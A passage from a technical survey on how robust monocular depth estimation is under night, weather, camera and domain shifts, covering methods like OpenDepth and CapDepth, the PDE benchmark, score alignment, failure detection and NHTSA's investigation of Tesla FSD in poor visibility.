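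The ablation also suggests that the gains are modest. Consistency training with ordinary strong augmentation scored 0.911 on dark DA-2K images, barely above V2's 0.910. Partial versions of the method scored 0.914 and 0.916, and the complete version scored 0.923.

Some of the comparison scores also need checking. Depth Anything V1 and V2 have identical Abs Rel and δ1 scores on RobotCar night images, which is unlikely for separately trained networks. V1's scores are probably the wrong ones, since partial versions of DepthAnything-AC score almost the same as V2. The comparison in *OpenDepth* also gives V1 and V2 identical scores, although the paper reports retesting every model.

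### OpenDepth turns an image editor into a depth estimator

*OpenDepth*, from October 2026, reports much larger gains. It starts from Step1X-Edit, a network that edits photographs according to written instructions. Turning day into night, for example, requires changing colours and lighting while keeping shapes in place, which is close to what robust depth estimation requires. Generating images from text alone depends less on preserving the layout of a particular photograph.

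An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of features. The editing network receives this grid beside an empty one and fills in the depth in a single pass, with no text instruction. It also outputs a second grid that represents the photograph. Training adds small LoRA adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The training set has only 79,000 images, of which 59,000 are rendered and 20,000 are real street scenes from Cityscapes. Each clean image x has a degraded copy x′, and both share the same ground truth. The loss is

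L = L_depth(x) + L_depth(x′) + L_feat + L_recon

L_feat aligns the network's internal features for the clean and degraded versions of the image. In each of four early blocks, it takes 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is zero when the features point in the same direction. L_recon is the squared difference between the photograph grid predicted from the degraded image and the encoded clean photograph, so the network has to recover the clean image as well as the depth. Both losses treat the clean version as a fixed target, so training can't reduce the difference by making the clean features worse.

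The ablation adds the parts one at a time (Abs Rel):

| Training | nuScenes night | RobotCar night | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.180 | 0.204 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| With degraded copies | 0.166 | 0.196 | 0.118 | 0.097 |
| With feature alignment | 0.148 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.094 |
| With image reconstruction | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.085 |

On nuScenes night images, feature alignment helped most. In rain, nearly all of the gain came from reconstruction, although the training included no artificial rain. Training on degraded images also worked better with the true depth as the target than with the model's own estimate from the clean image (0.145 against 0.153 on nuScenes night images). DepthAnything-AC cannot use true depth because its training images are unlabeled.

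### How much of OpenDepth's lead is robustness

The next table compares the complete model with the two Depth Anything models.

| Test images | Depth Anything V2 | DepthAnything-AC | OpenDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, clean | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| KITTI-C, dark | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| KITTI-C, snow | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| KITTI-C, motion blur | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.118 |
| KITTI-C, Gaussian noise | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.141 |
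| nuScenes, night | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.145 |
| RobotCar, night | 0.239 | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| DrivingStereo, rain | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| DrivingStereo, fog | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| DrivingStereo, cloud | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.125 |

OpenDepth's errors in real night, rain and fog are 17% to 27% lower than DepthAnything-AC's. But its error on clean KITTI images is also 24% lower, so much of the improvement could come from better depth estimation in general. Under simulated corruption, OpenDepth loses more accuracy than Depth Anything V2. Darkness raises OpenDepth's error by 0.063 and V2's by 0.047, and snow raises them by 0.054 and 0.032.

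The evidence that editing models are naturally more robust is also mixed. In a comparison on the same 59,000 images, an editing-based model preserved the shape of scenes better than Lotus, which builds on Stable Diffusion. But the editing network is much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training type. FE2E, another depth model made from an image editor, had an Abs Rel of 0.219 on nuScenes night scenes, almost the same as Lotus at 0.221. OpenDepth scored 0.180 before any training on degraded images, but the Cityscapes images may account for some of the gap because they resemble the test scenes.

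*OpenDepth* lists Gaussian noise as a corruption absent from its training, but only that exact type of noise is absent, since every degraded training image is dark and contains simulated photon and sensor noise. Rain is a better test of transfer. The paper also compares loss weights, data mixtures and alignment layers on the same four real test sets used for its main results. Some differences were large enough to matter; halving the weight on degraded images, for instance, raised the nuScenes error from 0.145 to 0.159. As in the RoboDepth competition, tuning on the test images probably makes the final scores look better than they would on new images.

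Distant objects remain a weakness. OpenDepth predicts inverse depth, which gives little weight to depth differences between distant objects. At night it separates nearby objects well but can merge distant buildings with the road. In a few very dark images it places the sky at a finite distance. The scores hardly reflect these errors, because the ground truth excludes everything beyond 80 m.

OpenDepth takes 704 milliseconds per image and 25 GB of memory on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 m in that time. Lotus takes 230 milliseconds and 6.4 GB. OpenDepth would need to be much smaller to run in a vehicle, but it could already supply pseudo-labels for training a faster model.

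### Captions and neighbouring frames as extra evidence

CapDepth, the method from *Beyond Visual Ambiguity*, builds on Stable Diffusion. A vision-language model captions the image in short statements such as "the car is in front of the trees". A text encoder turns the caption into features, giving more weight to words for objects and positions. These features adjust the image features as the network produces its depth map.

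CapDepth does well on DrivingStereo, where its Abs Rel in fog is 0.071, compared with 0.103 for Depth Anything V2. On 120 rainy night images from nuScenes, where extra information would be most useful, its Abs Rel is slightly worse than V2's (0.249 against 0.230) and its δ1 is about the same (0.683 against 0.681).

The caption experiments raise doubts about what the text contributes (Abs Rel on rainy nights):

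| Caption | Abs Rel |
|---|---|
| None | 0.282 |
| Short captions from an older model | 0.257 |
| Full captions, with relations reversed at 50% probability | 0.256 |
| Full captions | 0.249 |

At night, captions in which each relation, such as "in front of", had an even chance of being reversed kept about four fifths of the improvement over no caption. Such relations no longer indicate which object is nearer, so most of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps the names of the objects or giving the network the kind of input it had in training. On glass and mirrors, however, captions with reversed relations were no better than none.

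The comparisons with other models also have problems. CapDepth's RMSE on rainy nights is 0.022 and Marigold's is 8.5, which suggests that one error is in inverse depth and the other in metres. In rain, the Abs Rel values for Depth Anything V1 and V2 are the reverse of those Sun and colleagues report, although the δ1 values match. If the values were swapped by mistake, correcting them would reduce CapDepth's improvement over V2 in rain from 23% to 18%.

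Neighbouring video frames are a more direct source of missing information. *Instant Video Models* (2025) adds small stabilising modules to Depth Anything V2 so that it can use earlier frames when the current one is damaged. The base model stays frozen because fine-tuning it on the small video dataset quickly led to overfitting. The corruptions include missing patches, missing frames, heavy JPEG compression and impulse noise. Each stabiliser is trained on the same corruption used to test it, so this too is evidence about robustness to corruptions known in advance.

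### Size, data or pre-training

The perturbation study by Liu and colleagues shows that the effect of model size on robustness depends on the model family, whereas the 2023 benchmark concluded that larger models tend to be less robust. The DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion parameters had more stable features than the one with 304 million, under every alteration and on all three datasets. In the CLIP family, the larger models were usually less stable. The study measured feature stability, not depth errors, but its results are enough to rule out a general rule that larger models are less robust.

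A depth model does not have to be large to be robust. Sun and colleagues tested the smallest version of Depth Anything V2, which has about 25 million parameters, roughly as many as a ResNet-50. It matches DynaDepth's accuracy on clean images and is far more robust. Size still contributed indirectly, because the small model learned from the pseudo-labels of a much larger teacher.

The first two Depth Anything models can be compared at the same size. On DA-2K, V2 scores higher than V1 on clean images (0.952 against 0.884) and in fog (0.922 against 0.836). Its Abs Rel error is also lower on nuScenes night images (0.200 against 0.232) but slightly higher in real fog (0.103 against 0.098). Changing the training data and labels can therefore improve a model considerably without making it larger, though the gains vary with the conditions.

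The quantity of depth data seems to matter less than its variety and what the network learned beforehand. Lotus trained on 59,000 rendered images, about a thousandth as many images as the first Depth Anything used, and had slightly lower errors on nuScenes at night (0.221 against 0.232) and in rain (0.122 against 0.133). It also had a lower error at night than EC-Depth (0.221 against 0.243), although EC-Depth had trained on simulated darkness and noise. Lotus had the advantages of a much larger network and Stable Diffusion's earlier training on a vast range of pictures.

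Broad pre-training is the best-supported explanation for the improvement since 2023. It fits the results for frozen DINOv2 features and the older finding that ImageNet pre-training halves the error in fog. The evidence doesn't yet fully separate its effect from other causes, because the general-purpose models also train on varied depth data, and some use large networks or large teacher models. Depth Pro also has broad training but does poorly in snow, so the details of training matter too.

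## Changing the scene and the camera instead of the image, 2025 and 2026

Corruption test suites degrade finished images. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025), Jack Nugent and colleagues at Princeton University instead changed one aspect of the scene or the camera at a time and rendered clean images. They tested nine general-purpose depth models on this benchmark, called PDE (Procedural Depth Evaluation). The models performed well under new lighting, but less well with a tilted camera or a different zoom.

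### How PDE works

Nugent and colleagues built 38 scenes with Infinigen, a program that generates 3D scenes from randomised code. Each scene centres on a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. They then applied 12 kinds of change, with up to 60 settings each, for a total of 13,693 scene variations:

- **Camera:** roll, pan or tilt, and a "dolly zoom", which changes the focal length while moving the camera so that the object stays about the same size in the image.
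- **Light and surfaces:** different lamps, a new material on the object, or new materials on everything.
- **Object:** turning it, moving it, resizing it, changing its shape (by opening a cabinet's doors, for example), or hiding 10 to 40% of it behind bars.
- **Background:** an unlikely setting, such as a chair under water.

The renderer supplies exact ground truth, and none of the nine models had trained on Infinigen scenes. Nugent and colleagues compute their main scores only on the pixels of the central object, after scaling and shifting each prediction to fit the ground truth for those pixels. The resulting errors are very small, so they report Abs Rel as a percentage, and 1.80 in their tables is 0.018 on the usual scale.

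### Three measures of robustness

Let x₀ be a model's depth map for the original scene, x₁ to x_N its depth maps for the variations, and gᵢ the ground truth for each. Δ is the relative difference between two depth maps. PDE has three measures, and lower is better for all of them:

- Average error: μ = (1/(N+1))·Σ Δ(xᵢ, gᵢ)
- Accuracy instability: σ = (1/N)·Σ (Δ(xᵢ, gᵢ) − μ)²
- Self-inconsistency: κ = (1/N)·Σ Δ(xᵢ, x₀)²

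A model's accuracy can stay the same while its predictions change. Suppose two points on a chair are both 2 m away, and the model places them at 2.2 m and 2.0 m when a lamp is on the left. Moving only the lamp to the right changes the predictions to 2.0 m and 2.2 m. The average error is 5% both times, so the instability is zero, but the predicted depth of each point has changed by 20 cm and the two depth maps differ by about 9.5%.

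The reverse can't happen while the true depth stays the same, because identical depth maps have identical errors. Like RoboDepth's mRR, both measures can give a good score to a model that always returns the same wrong depth map, so they should be reported with the average error.

Self-inconsistency works only for changes that leave the object's depth map the same or alter it in a way the evaluators can undo, as roll does. Nugent and colleagues calculated it for five of the nine models because the other four predict depth with an unknown shift.

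The formula defines instability as a variance, but the published scores behave like standard deviations, in percentage points. With scale as the only correction, for instance, average instability is 34% of average error both for Abs Rel (1.12 of 3.31) and for RMSE in centimetres (12.47 of 36.96). The ratio of a variance to an error would change with the units. The self-inconsistency scores also look like ordinary percentages rather than squared ones.

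### Light was easier than camera changes

The table gives averages over the nine models, or over five for self-inconsistency. Nugent and colleagues examined unlikely backgrounds separately.

| Change | Average error (%) | Instability (points) | Self-inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly zoom | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Camera pan or tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 | – |
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
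| Object material | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| All materials | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Object turned | 1.74 | 0.31 | – |
| Object moved | 1.75 | 0.26 | – |
| Object resized | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Object reshaped | 1.68 | 0.40 | – |
| Object behind bars | 1.97 | 0.35 | – |

Dolly zoom causes about three times as much instability as lighting. The lighting result still resembles the lamp example above, because new lamps change the depth map by 1.44% but barely change the size of the error.

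Nugent and colleagues did not make the different kinds of change equally strong, so the ranking depends partly on the settings they chose. Their lighting tests include strong shadows, but people can still judge depth easily in the images, so the result is compatible with the large errors on real night drives, where darkness hides objects altogether.

Bars in front of an object gave the second-highest average error. In one case, Depth Anything V2 estimated a chair's depth correctly when a few bars stood in front of it, but made the seat nearly vertical when there were more bars.

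Depth Pro had the lowest average error (1.24%), ahead of UniDepthV2 (1.40%), which also predicts depth in metres. Much of this lead came from its sharper outlines. When Nugent and colleagues ignored pixels near the object's edge, UniDepthV2 and another model, MoGe, came close to Depth Pro.

Depth Pro's reputation for poor robustness in this test is only partly justified. Its overall instability is 0.30, against 0.27 for UniDepthV2, and it was the most stable model under dolly zoom. It was much less stable under roll (0.50 against 0.32). In one rolled image of a fish, it predicted that the middle of the body was nearest to the camera, when in fact the head was.

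### Why a tilted camera causes trouble

General-purpose models train on images that vary widely in light and colour but little in tilt, because people usually hold a camera roughly upright. A network that judges distance by an object's position on the ground can therefore get that distance wrong when the camera tilts.

In a second test of how MonoDepth responds to camera angle, van Dijk and de Croon cropped KITTI images at different heights to imitate a camera pitching up or down by 2 to 3 degrees. The horizon in the predicted depth maps moved by only 71% of the true shift, and the estimated distances to obstacles changed. Tilting the crops to imitate camera roll gave a similar result.

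In the earlier example of a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 40 m ahead meets the road 28 pixels below the horizon. If braking tips the camera down by one degree, the whole scene moves up by about 12 pixels. A network that ignored this shift would place the car at 71 m, and one that corrected for 71% of it would place the car at 46 m. Both would make the dangerous error of overestimating the distance, and would do so just when the driver is braking.

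Roll affects the two sides of the road differently. With two degrees of uncorrected roll, a car 40 m ahead and 5 m to one side would seem 45 m away, while one equally far to the other side would seem 36 m away. Van Dijk and de Croon name suspension movement and sloping ground as sources of variation in KITTI. Cornering, a heavy load in the boot and a badly fitted camera would have similar effects. These tilts are usually small, and Depth Pro's roll errors in the fish scene were worst at large angles, so PDE may overstate the problem for cars. It would be more serious for a drone or a leaning motorcycle.

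A change of lens disturbs the size cue. If a network learned the sizes of cars through a lens with a focal length of 700 pixels, it would place a car that is 40 m away at 56 m when given images from a wider lens with a focal length of 500 pixels. A car's camera rarely zooms during a drive, but a manufacturer may use the same network with different cameras, and cropping or resizing an image has a similar effect.

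Dolly zoom is a harder version of this test because the object stays the same size in the image while its distance changes. For example, when a camera moves from 2 m to 4 m from the front of a cabinet and its focal length doubles, the front stays the same size. If the cabinet is 1 m deep, its back goes from 1.5 times as far from the camera as its front to 1.25 times. The network has to detect that the perspective has become flatter. Depth Pro, which estimates focal length from the image, had the lowest error here, though the test can't show that this was the reason.

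### From KITTI to another car and another city

A real change of location usually alters the camera, the streets and the range of distances together. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared KITTI-trained models, without further training, on 476 images from Argoverse, a driving dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh.

| Model trained on KITTI | δ1 on KITTI | δ1 on Argoverse |
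|---|---|---|
| BTS | 0.956 | 0.307 |
| AdaBins | 0.949 | 0.383 |
| P3Depth | 0.953 | 0.277 |
| NeWCRFs | 0.974 | 0.311 |
| DINOv3-L with a standard depth decoder | 0.986 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-L with the new method | 0.988 | 0.730 |

Models that predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for about 95% of KITTI pixels did so for only about 30 to 40% of Argoverse pixels. This drop is much larger than the differences between the models on KITTI. A new method that combines features from several layers of DINOv3 raises this fraction, called δ1, by 0.002 on KITTI and 0.053 on Argoverse.

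Pre-training again seems to matter more than model size. NeWCRFs has 270 million parameters and DINOv3-L has 342 million, yet DINOv3-L's δ1 on Argoverse is more than twice as high. The comparison is imperfect because Wang, Wang and Yang also varied the scale and rotation of their training images, which may help with a new camera. The Argoverse test also includes depths up to 150 m, while the KITTI test stops at 80 m.

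Wrong overall scale explains only some of the loss. SIlog measures how much the log error varies within an image, regardless of overall scale. For the standard DINOv3-L model, it rises from 0.062 on KITTI to 0.317 on Argoverse, so the relative distances are worse too.

Which dataset looks harder can depend on whether the metric counts errors in scale. *iDisc* (Piccinelli, Sakaridis and Yu, 2023) introduced a network that transferred better than BTS or AdaBins. After training on KITTI, the network had a δ1 of 0.560 on Argoverse but only 0.350 on DDAD, another driving dataset. However, its scale-invariant error (SIlog) was lower on DDAD, at 0.294 against 0.334. The network therefore judged relative distances better on DDAD, even though its distances in metres were less accurate there.

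Retraining on the new data does not always solve the problem. In *Discriminately Treating Motion Components Evolves Joint Depth and Ego-Motion Learning* (2025), several self-supervised networks with strong KITTI results lost accuracy or failed to converge when trained on DDAD and nuScenes. KITTI has clear daytime images and few close objects near the centre of the view, so it may have favoured designs that work only in such conditions.

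The usual KITTI evaluation can also hide some errors. *GenDepth* (2023), which describes a network for cameras with different parameters, points out that a common crop excludes the upper part of the image from the score. That region can contain the top of a nearby lorry, though evaluators often regard it as irrelevant to safety.

### A challenge with no training set

*The Fourth Monocular Depth Estimation Challenge* (Obukhov, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) provided a broader test of unfamiliar places, using urban, industrial, agricultural, natural and indoor scenes from the SYNS-Patches dataset. The dataset's lidar measurements cover about 78% of pixels, including sky, far more than KITTI's. SYNS-Patches has no training set, and teams could not see their test scores during the final phase, so they had less opportunity to tune their models on the test images.

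| Model | 3D F-score (%) | Abs Rel | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRI, the winner | 23.05 | 0.212 | 0.775 |
| PICO-MR, the previous winner | 22.58 | 0.220 | 0.762 |
| Marigold, unchanged | 17.01 | 0.294 | 0.657 |
| Depth Anything V2, unchanged | 14.34 | 0.336 | 0.663 |

The F-score, which decides the ranking, compares the predicted and measured scenes as 3D point clouds. The winner improved on the previous year's best by less than half a point. HRI started from the encoder of Metric3D V2, a general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on Cityscapes street scenes. Several other leading teams fine-tuned Depth Anything V2. All the methods still smeared depth across object edges, and thin structures and shiny surfaces remained difficult.

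The errors are large for models that do well on KITTI, but the evaluation may overstate them for Depth Anything V2. Earlier contests corrected only the median depth. In 2025 the organisers switched to fitting scale and shift so that relative-depth models could compete. They converted inverse-depth predictions into depth before fitting, but Depth Anything V2's predictions have an unknown shift in inverse depth, which fitting scale and shift in depth cannot remove.

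In the earlier example, a model outputs inverse depths of 9, 5 and 3 for three points at 10, 20 and 40 m. A fit in inverse depth recovers the distances exactly. If the evaluator first converts the outputs to 1/9, 1/5 and 1/3 and then fits them to depth, the fitted distances are 9.2, 21.3 and 39.5 m. The same prediction then has an Abs Rel of 0.053 instead of 0.

### BenchDepth's objections to alignment

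Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BenchDepth* that alignment distorts comparisons between models. They added random errors to perfect depth maps and found that alignment in inverse depth tolerated small errors better than alignment in depth, but large errors worse. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on whether each one outputs depth or inverse depth.

They also tested the effect of outliers by disturbing one square patch of a perfect depth map, then making the patch smaller and the errors inside it larger. Without alignment, δ1 improved as the patch shrank, because fewer pixels were wrong. With alignment, the trend was completely different, because a few huge errors pulled the fitted scale and shift away from the values that suited the other pixels. Least-squares alignment thus tends to favour smooth depth maps over sharp ones with occasional large errors at edges. A fitting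 method that discards outliers reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Their alternative is to give each model's unaligned depth map to systems that perform other tasks. They compared eight depth models on filling in sparse depth measurements, stereo matching, reconstructing a scene from one image, mapping a room from video, and answering spatial questions with a vision-language model. The relative version of Depth Anything V2 did best overall. It reduced errors in filling in sparse measurements by an average of 9.3%, while Metric3D V2 slightly increased them. The choice of depth model made little difference for spatial questions.

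In these tasks the evaluator doesn't align the predicted depth with the ground truth, but they don't test whether a model can estimate distance in metres from a single camera, because sparse measurements supply the scale in one task and a second camera does in another. Li and colleagues also trained several of the downstream systems on each model's depth maps, so those systems could learn to correct a consistent error.

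More accurate depth also does not always give a better result. In three of the eight rooms in the mapping task, the system did better on both measures with Depth Anything V2's estimates than with the true depth. The tasks measure how useful a depth map is to a particular system, not how accurate it is.

### How much error alignment can hide

Suppose obstacles stand 10, 20 and 40 m ahead of a car, and a network places them at 16, 24 and 40 m.

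| Correction | Distances after correction | Abs Rel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16, 24 and 40 m | 0.267 |
| Scale only | 14.7, 22.1 and 36.8 m | 0.219 |
| Scale and shift | 10, 20 and 40 m | 0 |

With both corrections, the prediction looks perfect even though the nearest obstacle is 6 m closer than the network estimated. A car at 50 km/h covers 6 m in 0.43 seconds, so if it started braking at a set estimated distance, it would brake 0.43 seconds too late.

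PDE's results show the same effect on real models. For the five models that Nugent and colleagues scored both ways, the average RMSE is about 12 cm after fitting scale and shift, but 37 cm after fitting scale alone. Neither figure includes errors in overall scale, because both fits remove them.

The choice also weakens the finding about light. For those five models, lighting instability rises from about 0.18 to 0.92 points when the fit corrects only scale, or from 56% to 82% of the average instability over all changes. The models are still more stable under new lighting than under camera roll (1.64), but a change of light evidently moves or stretches the estimated depths in ways that the shift correction had hidden.

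### When alignment is fair

Relative-depth models need some form of alignment because their outputs are not in metres. Giving up metric scale lets developers train on images from many unknown cameras. Guizilini (2023) explains in *Towards Zero Shot Scale Aware Monocular Depth Estimation* that a scale learned with one camera setup does not transfer directly to another, and that researchers turned to relative depth to get better results on unfamiliar images. The paper's method, ZeroDepth, tries to recover metric scale by giving the network information about the camera's geometry.

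A complete system can also get scale from other sources, such as the car's speed, the known height of its camera or a few radar measurements. BenchDepth's depth-filling task supports this defence. With 100 measured points per image, the relative version of Depth Anything V2 led to a lower RMSE than the metric version (0.191 m against 0.202 m). With one measured point, the metric version was slightly better (0.529 m against 0.533 m).

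A fair test therefore makes only corrections that the vehicle could make itself. An engineer can calibrate a camera once and apply the same scale to every image, so a test could allow one fixed scale for the whole drive. Fitting a new scale and shift to every image is reasonable for comparing the shapes that relative models predict, but it also removes errors that appear only when the car brakes or enters fog.

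## From depth error to road safety: failure detection, sensors and regulation up to December 2026

Even a test that allows only fair corrections does not show whether a car would stop in time. This is because a robustness score averages over pixels, images and usually several corruptions, while a crash depends on one object at one moment, the car's speed, and what the planning software and brakes do next.

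### How an average hides a missing obstacle

Even missing a pedestrian completely barely changes Abs Rel. With the camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers about 0.1% of a KITTI image at 30 m. If a network gives those pixels the background's depth of 60 m, the image's Abs Rel rises by 0.001, about a fifth of the difference between ACDepth and md4all-DD on nuScenes night images.

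*Introducing a Class-Aware Metric for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Bader, Eisemann and colleagues at Porsche, 2024) compares two models on one outdoor scene. Metric3D V2 had a lower mean absolute error than Depth Anything V2 (3.77 m against 6.00 m), but it blended a pole, a car mirror and some half-hidden objects into the background, while Depth Anything V2 showed their outlines.

Their own metric averages the error for each class of object, then gives more weight to classes near the camera and to those that cars often hit, based on 22,385 German accidents. By this metric, Depth Anything V2 does slightly better in that scene (28.98 against 29.97). The collision weights reflect how often cars hit something, not how badly people get hurt, so pedestrians (8%) count for much less than other cars (50%). The average for all cars can also hide a missed car.

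Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead measure how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of each error. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. These errors came from object detectors and trackers, but depth networks probably also make a few errors that matter a great deal and many more that hardly matter.

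### What a 25% error costs in braking distance

For an object moving at constant speed, Kaul and colleagues calculate the braking a car needs as

a = Δv² / (2·(R − Δv·t))

where R is the gap, Δv is the speed at which it closes, and t is the delay before the brakes act, 0.3 seconds in their tests.

Suppose a car plans to brake hard, at 6 m/s², for a stationary obstacle and starts braking as late as that plan allows, but the network overestimates the obstacle's distance by 25%.

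| Speed | Estimated gap when the car reacts | True gap | Distance lost | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20.2 m | 16.2 m | 4.0 m | 25 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 47.8 m | 38.3 m | 9.6 m | 39 km/h |
| 110 km/h | 87.0 m | 69.6 m | 17.4 m | 52 km/h |

If the error were 24%, δ1 would count the prediction as correct.

The table assumes that the car never brakes harder than planned. Braking at about 8 m/s² would still avoid the collision. Braking that hard is often possible on a dry road but may not be on a wet one. A real system also estimates the distance many times a second, so it can recover from a brief error, but an error caused by fog may last as long as the fog does.

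Underestimating the distance makes a car brake too early or for no reason, which can endanger the traffic behind it. Bader and colleagues suggest that overestimation may be the more serious error, but their metric treats both alike.

### Studies that connect depth with driving

Hardly any published work follows the whole chain from a corrupted image through a depth error to a collision. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closest. Its method gives driving planners the 3D positions of traffic lights and signs, which it works out with the depth model UniDepthV2. The paper compares day and night on nuScenes:

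| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Abs Rel | 0.088 | 0.160 |
| δ1 | 0.934 | 0.793 |
| Error of the planned path after 3 seconds | 0.88 m | 1.33 m |
| Collision rate at 1 second | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Collision rate at 2 seconds | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Collision rate at 3 seconds | 0.25% | 0.55% |

Depth and planning got worse together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other, because darkness also makes it harder for the planner to see other cars. The collision rates are based on very few cases, since 0.55% of the test set's roughly 600 night images is about three. A "collision" here means that the planned path overlaps the recorded position of another road user. No car drives the path, and the other road users cannot react.

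A second experiment changed only the depth model. On the planning benchmark NAVSIM-v2, a planner scored 25.1 without the lights and signs, 28.9 when UniDepthV2 located them and 27.8 when Depth Anything 3 did. Adding random errors to the depths lowered the score gradually, but it stayed above 25.1. This is better evidence that depth errors affect planning. However, the experiment varied the positions of lights and signs, not of obstacles. Fog may also shift all the depths in the same direction, unlike random errors.

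The link is clearer for small robots. *MonoMPC* (2025) describes 60 navigation experiments that compared a new planner with standard software, which builds its map of obstacles from estimated depth. The standard software failed in two main ways, both caused by errors in that depth. The errors changed over time, so simple corrections didn't fix them. The new planner uses a learned model to predict the worst-case clearance from obstacles, and in one example it avoided an obstacle whose estimated position was far off. The robots moved at no more than 1 m/s, so these results are only weak evidence about cars.

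Depth estimation can also be used to catch another system's mistakes. *FuzzRisk* (2024) presents a monitor that uses depth to recover objects missed by a 3D detector. The depth-based method was less accurate than the detector in normal conditions, but more robust to sensor noise and snow. It was weaker at night, so it would be less useful as a backup when a driver might especially want one.

### How a system can notice that its depth is unreliable

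A depth error is less dangerous if the system detects it, because the car can then slow down or alert the driver. Four kinds of warning signal are common.

**Predicted variance.** The network predicts a depth μ and an expected error σ for each pixel, and training minimises

L = (d − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ

where d is the true depth. A large σ reduces the first term where the network is wrong, but it increases the second. The network therefore does best when σ matches its usual error. If the training images contain no fog, though, nothing teaches the network to raise σ in fog.

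*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, 2025) combined five uncertainty methods with Depth Anything V2 and found fine-tuning with a loss of this kind the most promising. The four test datasets cover a wide range of depths, but they do not form a series of increasingly severe corruptions.

**Disagreement** between depth estimates of the same image reveals errors, because where the estimates differ, at least one is wrong. The estimates can come from several separately trained networks or from one network given several altered copies of the image. *ZeroStereo* (2025) uses the version that takes the least computation, comparing the depth map of an image with that of its mirror image. The resulting confidence is low at edges, on thin objects and in areas without texture.

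*ZeroStereo* then rescales the confidence within each image to a range of 0 to 1. This shows which parts of an image are least reliable, but it can't show that fog has made the whole image unreliable. Agreement can also be misleading, because two copies of a black patch can produce the same wrong depth, and consistency training makes this more likely.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A program can store the typical features of the training images and raise an alarm when a new image's features are far from them. This can detect fog over a whole image, but it may flag unfamiliar images that are not difficult and miss dangerous ones that look familiar, such as an unlit pedestrian on an ordinary dark road. The alarm may also be less sensitive when the backbone is robust, because fog then barely changes the features.

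To build a **conformal interval**, developers measure a model's errors on a separate calibration set and choose a margin wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. If the margin is 15%, a car estimated to be 40 m away gets an interval of 34 to 46 m. Whatever the model, the method guarantees that the intervals contain the true distance at least 90% of the time on average, provided new cases come from the same conditions as the calibration set.

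Fog violates that condition. If the errors follow a bell curve and fog doubles their spread, the same interval covers only 59% of cases. Recalibrating on foggy images would restore the coverage in similar fog, but the car would have to detect when to switch to the new calibration. Even on a clear day, intervals that contain the true depth at 90% of all pixels may miss it at every pixel of a pedestrian.

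There is little evidence on how well any of these signals stays calibrated as a depth model's input becomes more corrupted. The best-known test comes from image recognition, where Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that confidence became less reliable under stronger corruption with every method they tried, though ensembles of separately trained networks remained the most reliable. The same may well be true of depth. Researchers could test this on KITTI-C with little effort by reporting how often the true depth falls inside the predicted interval at each severity level.

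### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The main US investigation into camera-based driving in poor visibility concerns a failed warning. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. It relies only on cameras, and a separate "degradation detection system" is meant to detect when their view is too poor.

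NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crash reports. It ended this stage in March 2026. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

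On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis. Its opening document covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six more incidents to examine. Tesla had begun updating the warning system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

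In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and requests the visibility or fog density where Tesla knows it. RoboDepth's severity levels lack physical quantities of this kind. NHTSA also asks how often the warning system was right and wrong, how many of its training examples show fog, glare or dust, and why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

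The reduced-visibility conditions that NHTSA is investigating, such as glare, fog and dust, overlap little with those that depth researchers usually test. NHTSA's definition leaves out ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them. RoboDepth simulates fog but not glare or dust.

None of these documents attributes a crash to depth estimation. The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. A system could lose track of a car because it misjudged the distance, failed to recognise the car, or failed to follow it between frames. FSD also uses several cameras and video, so the crashes are not direct evidence about models that estimate depth from a single image.

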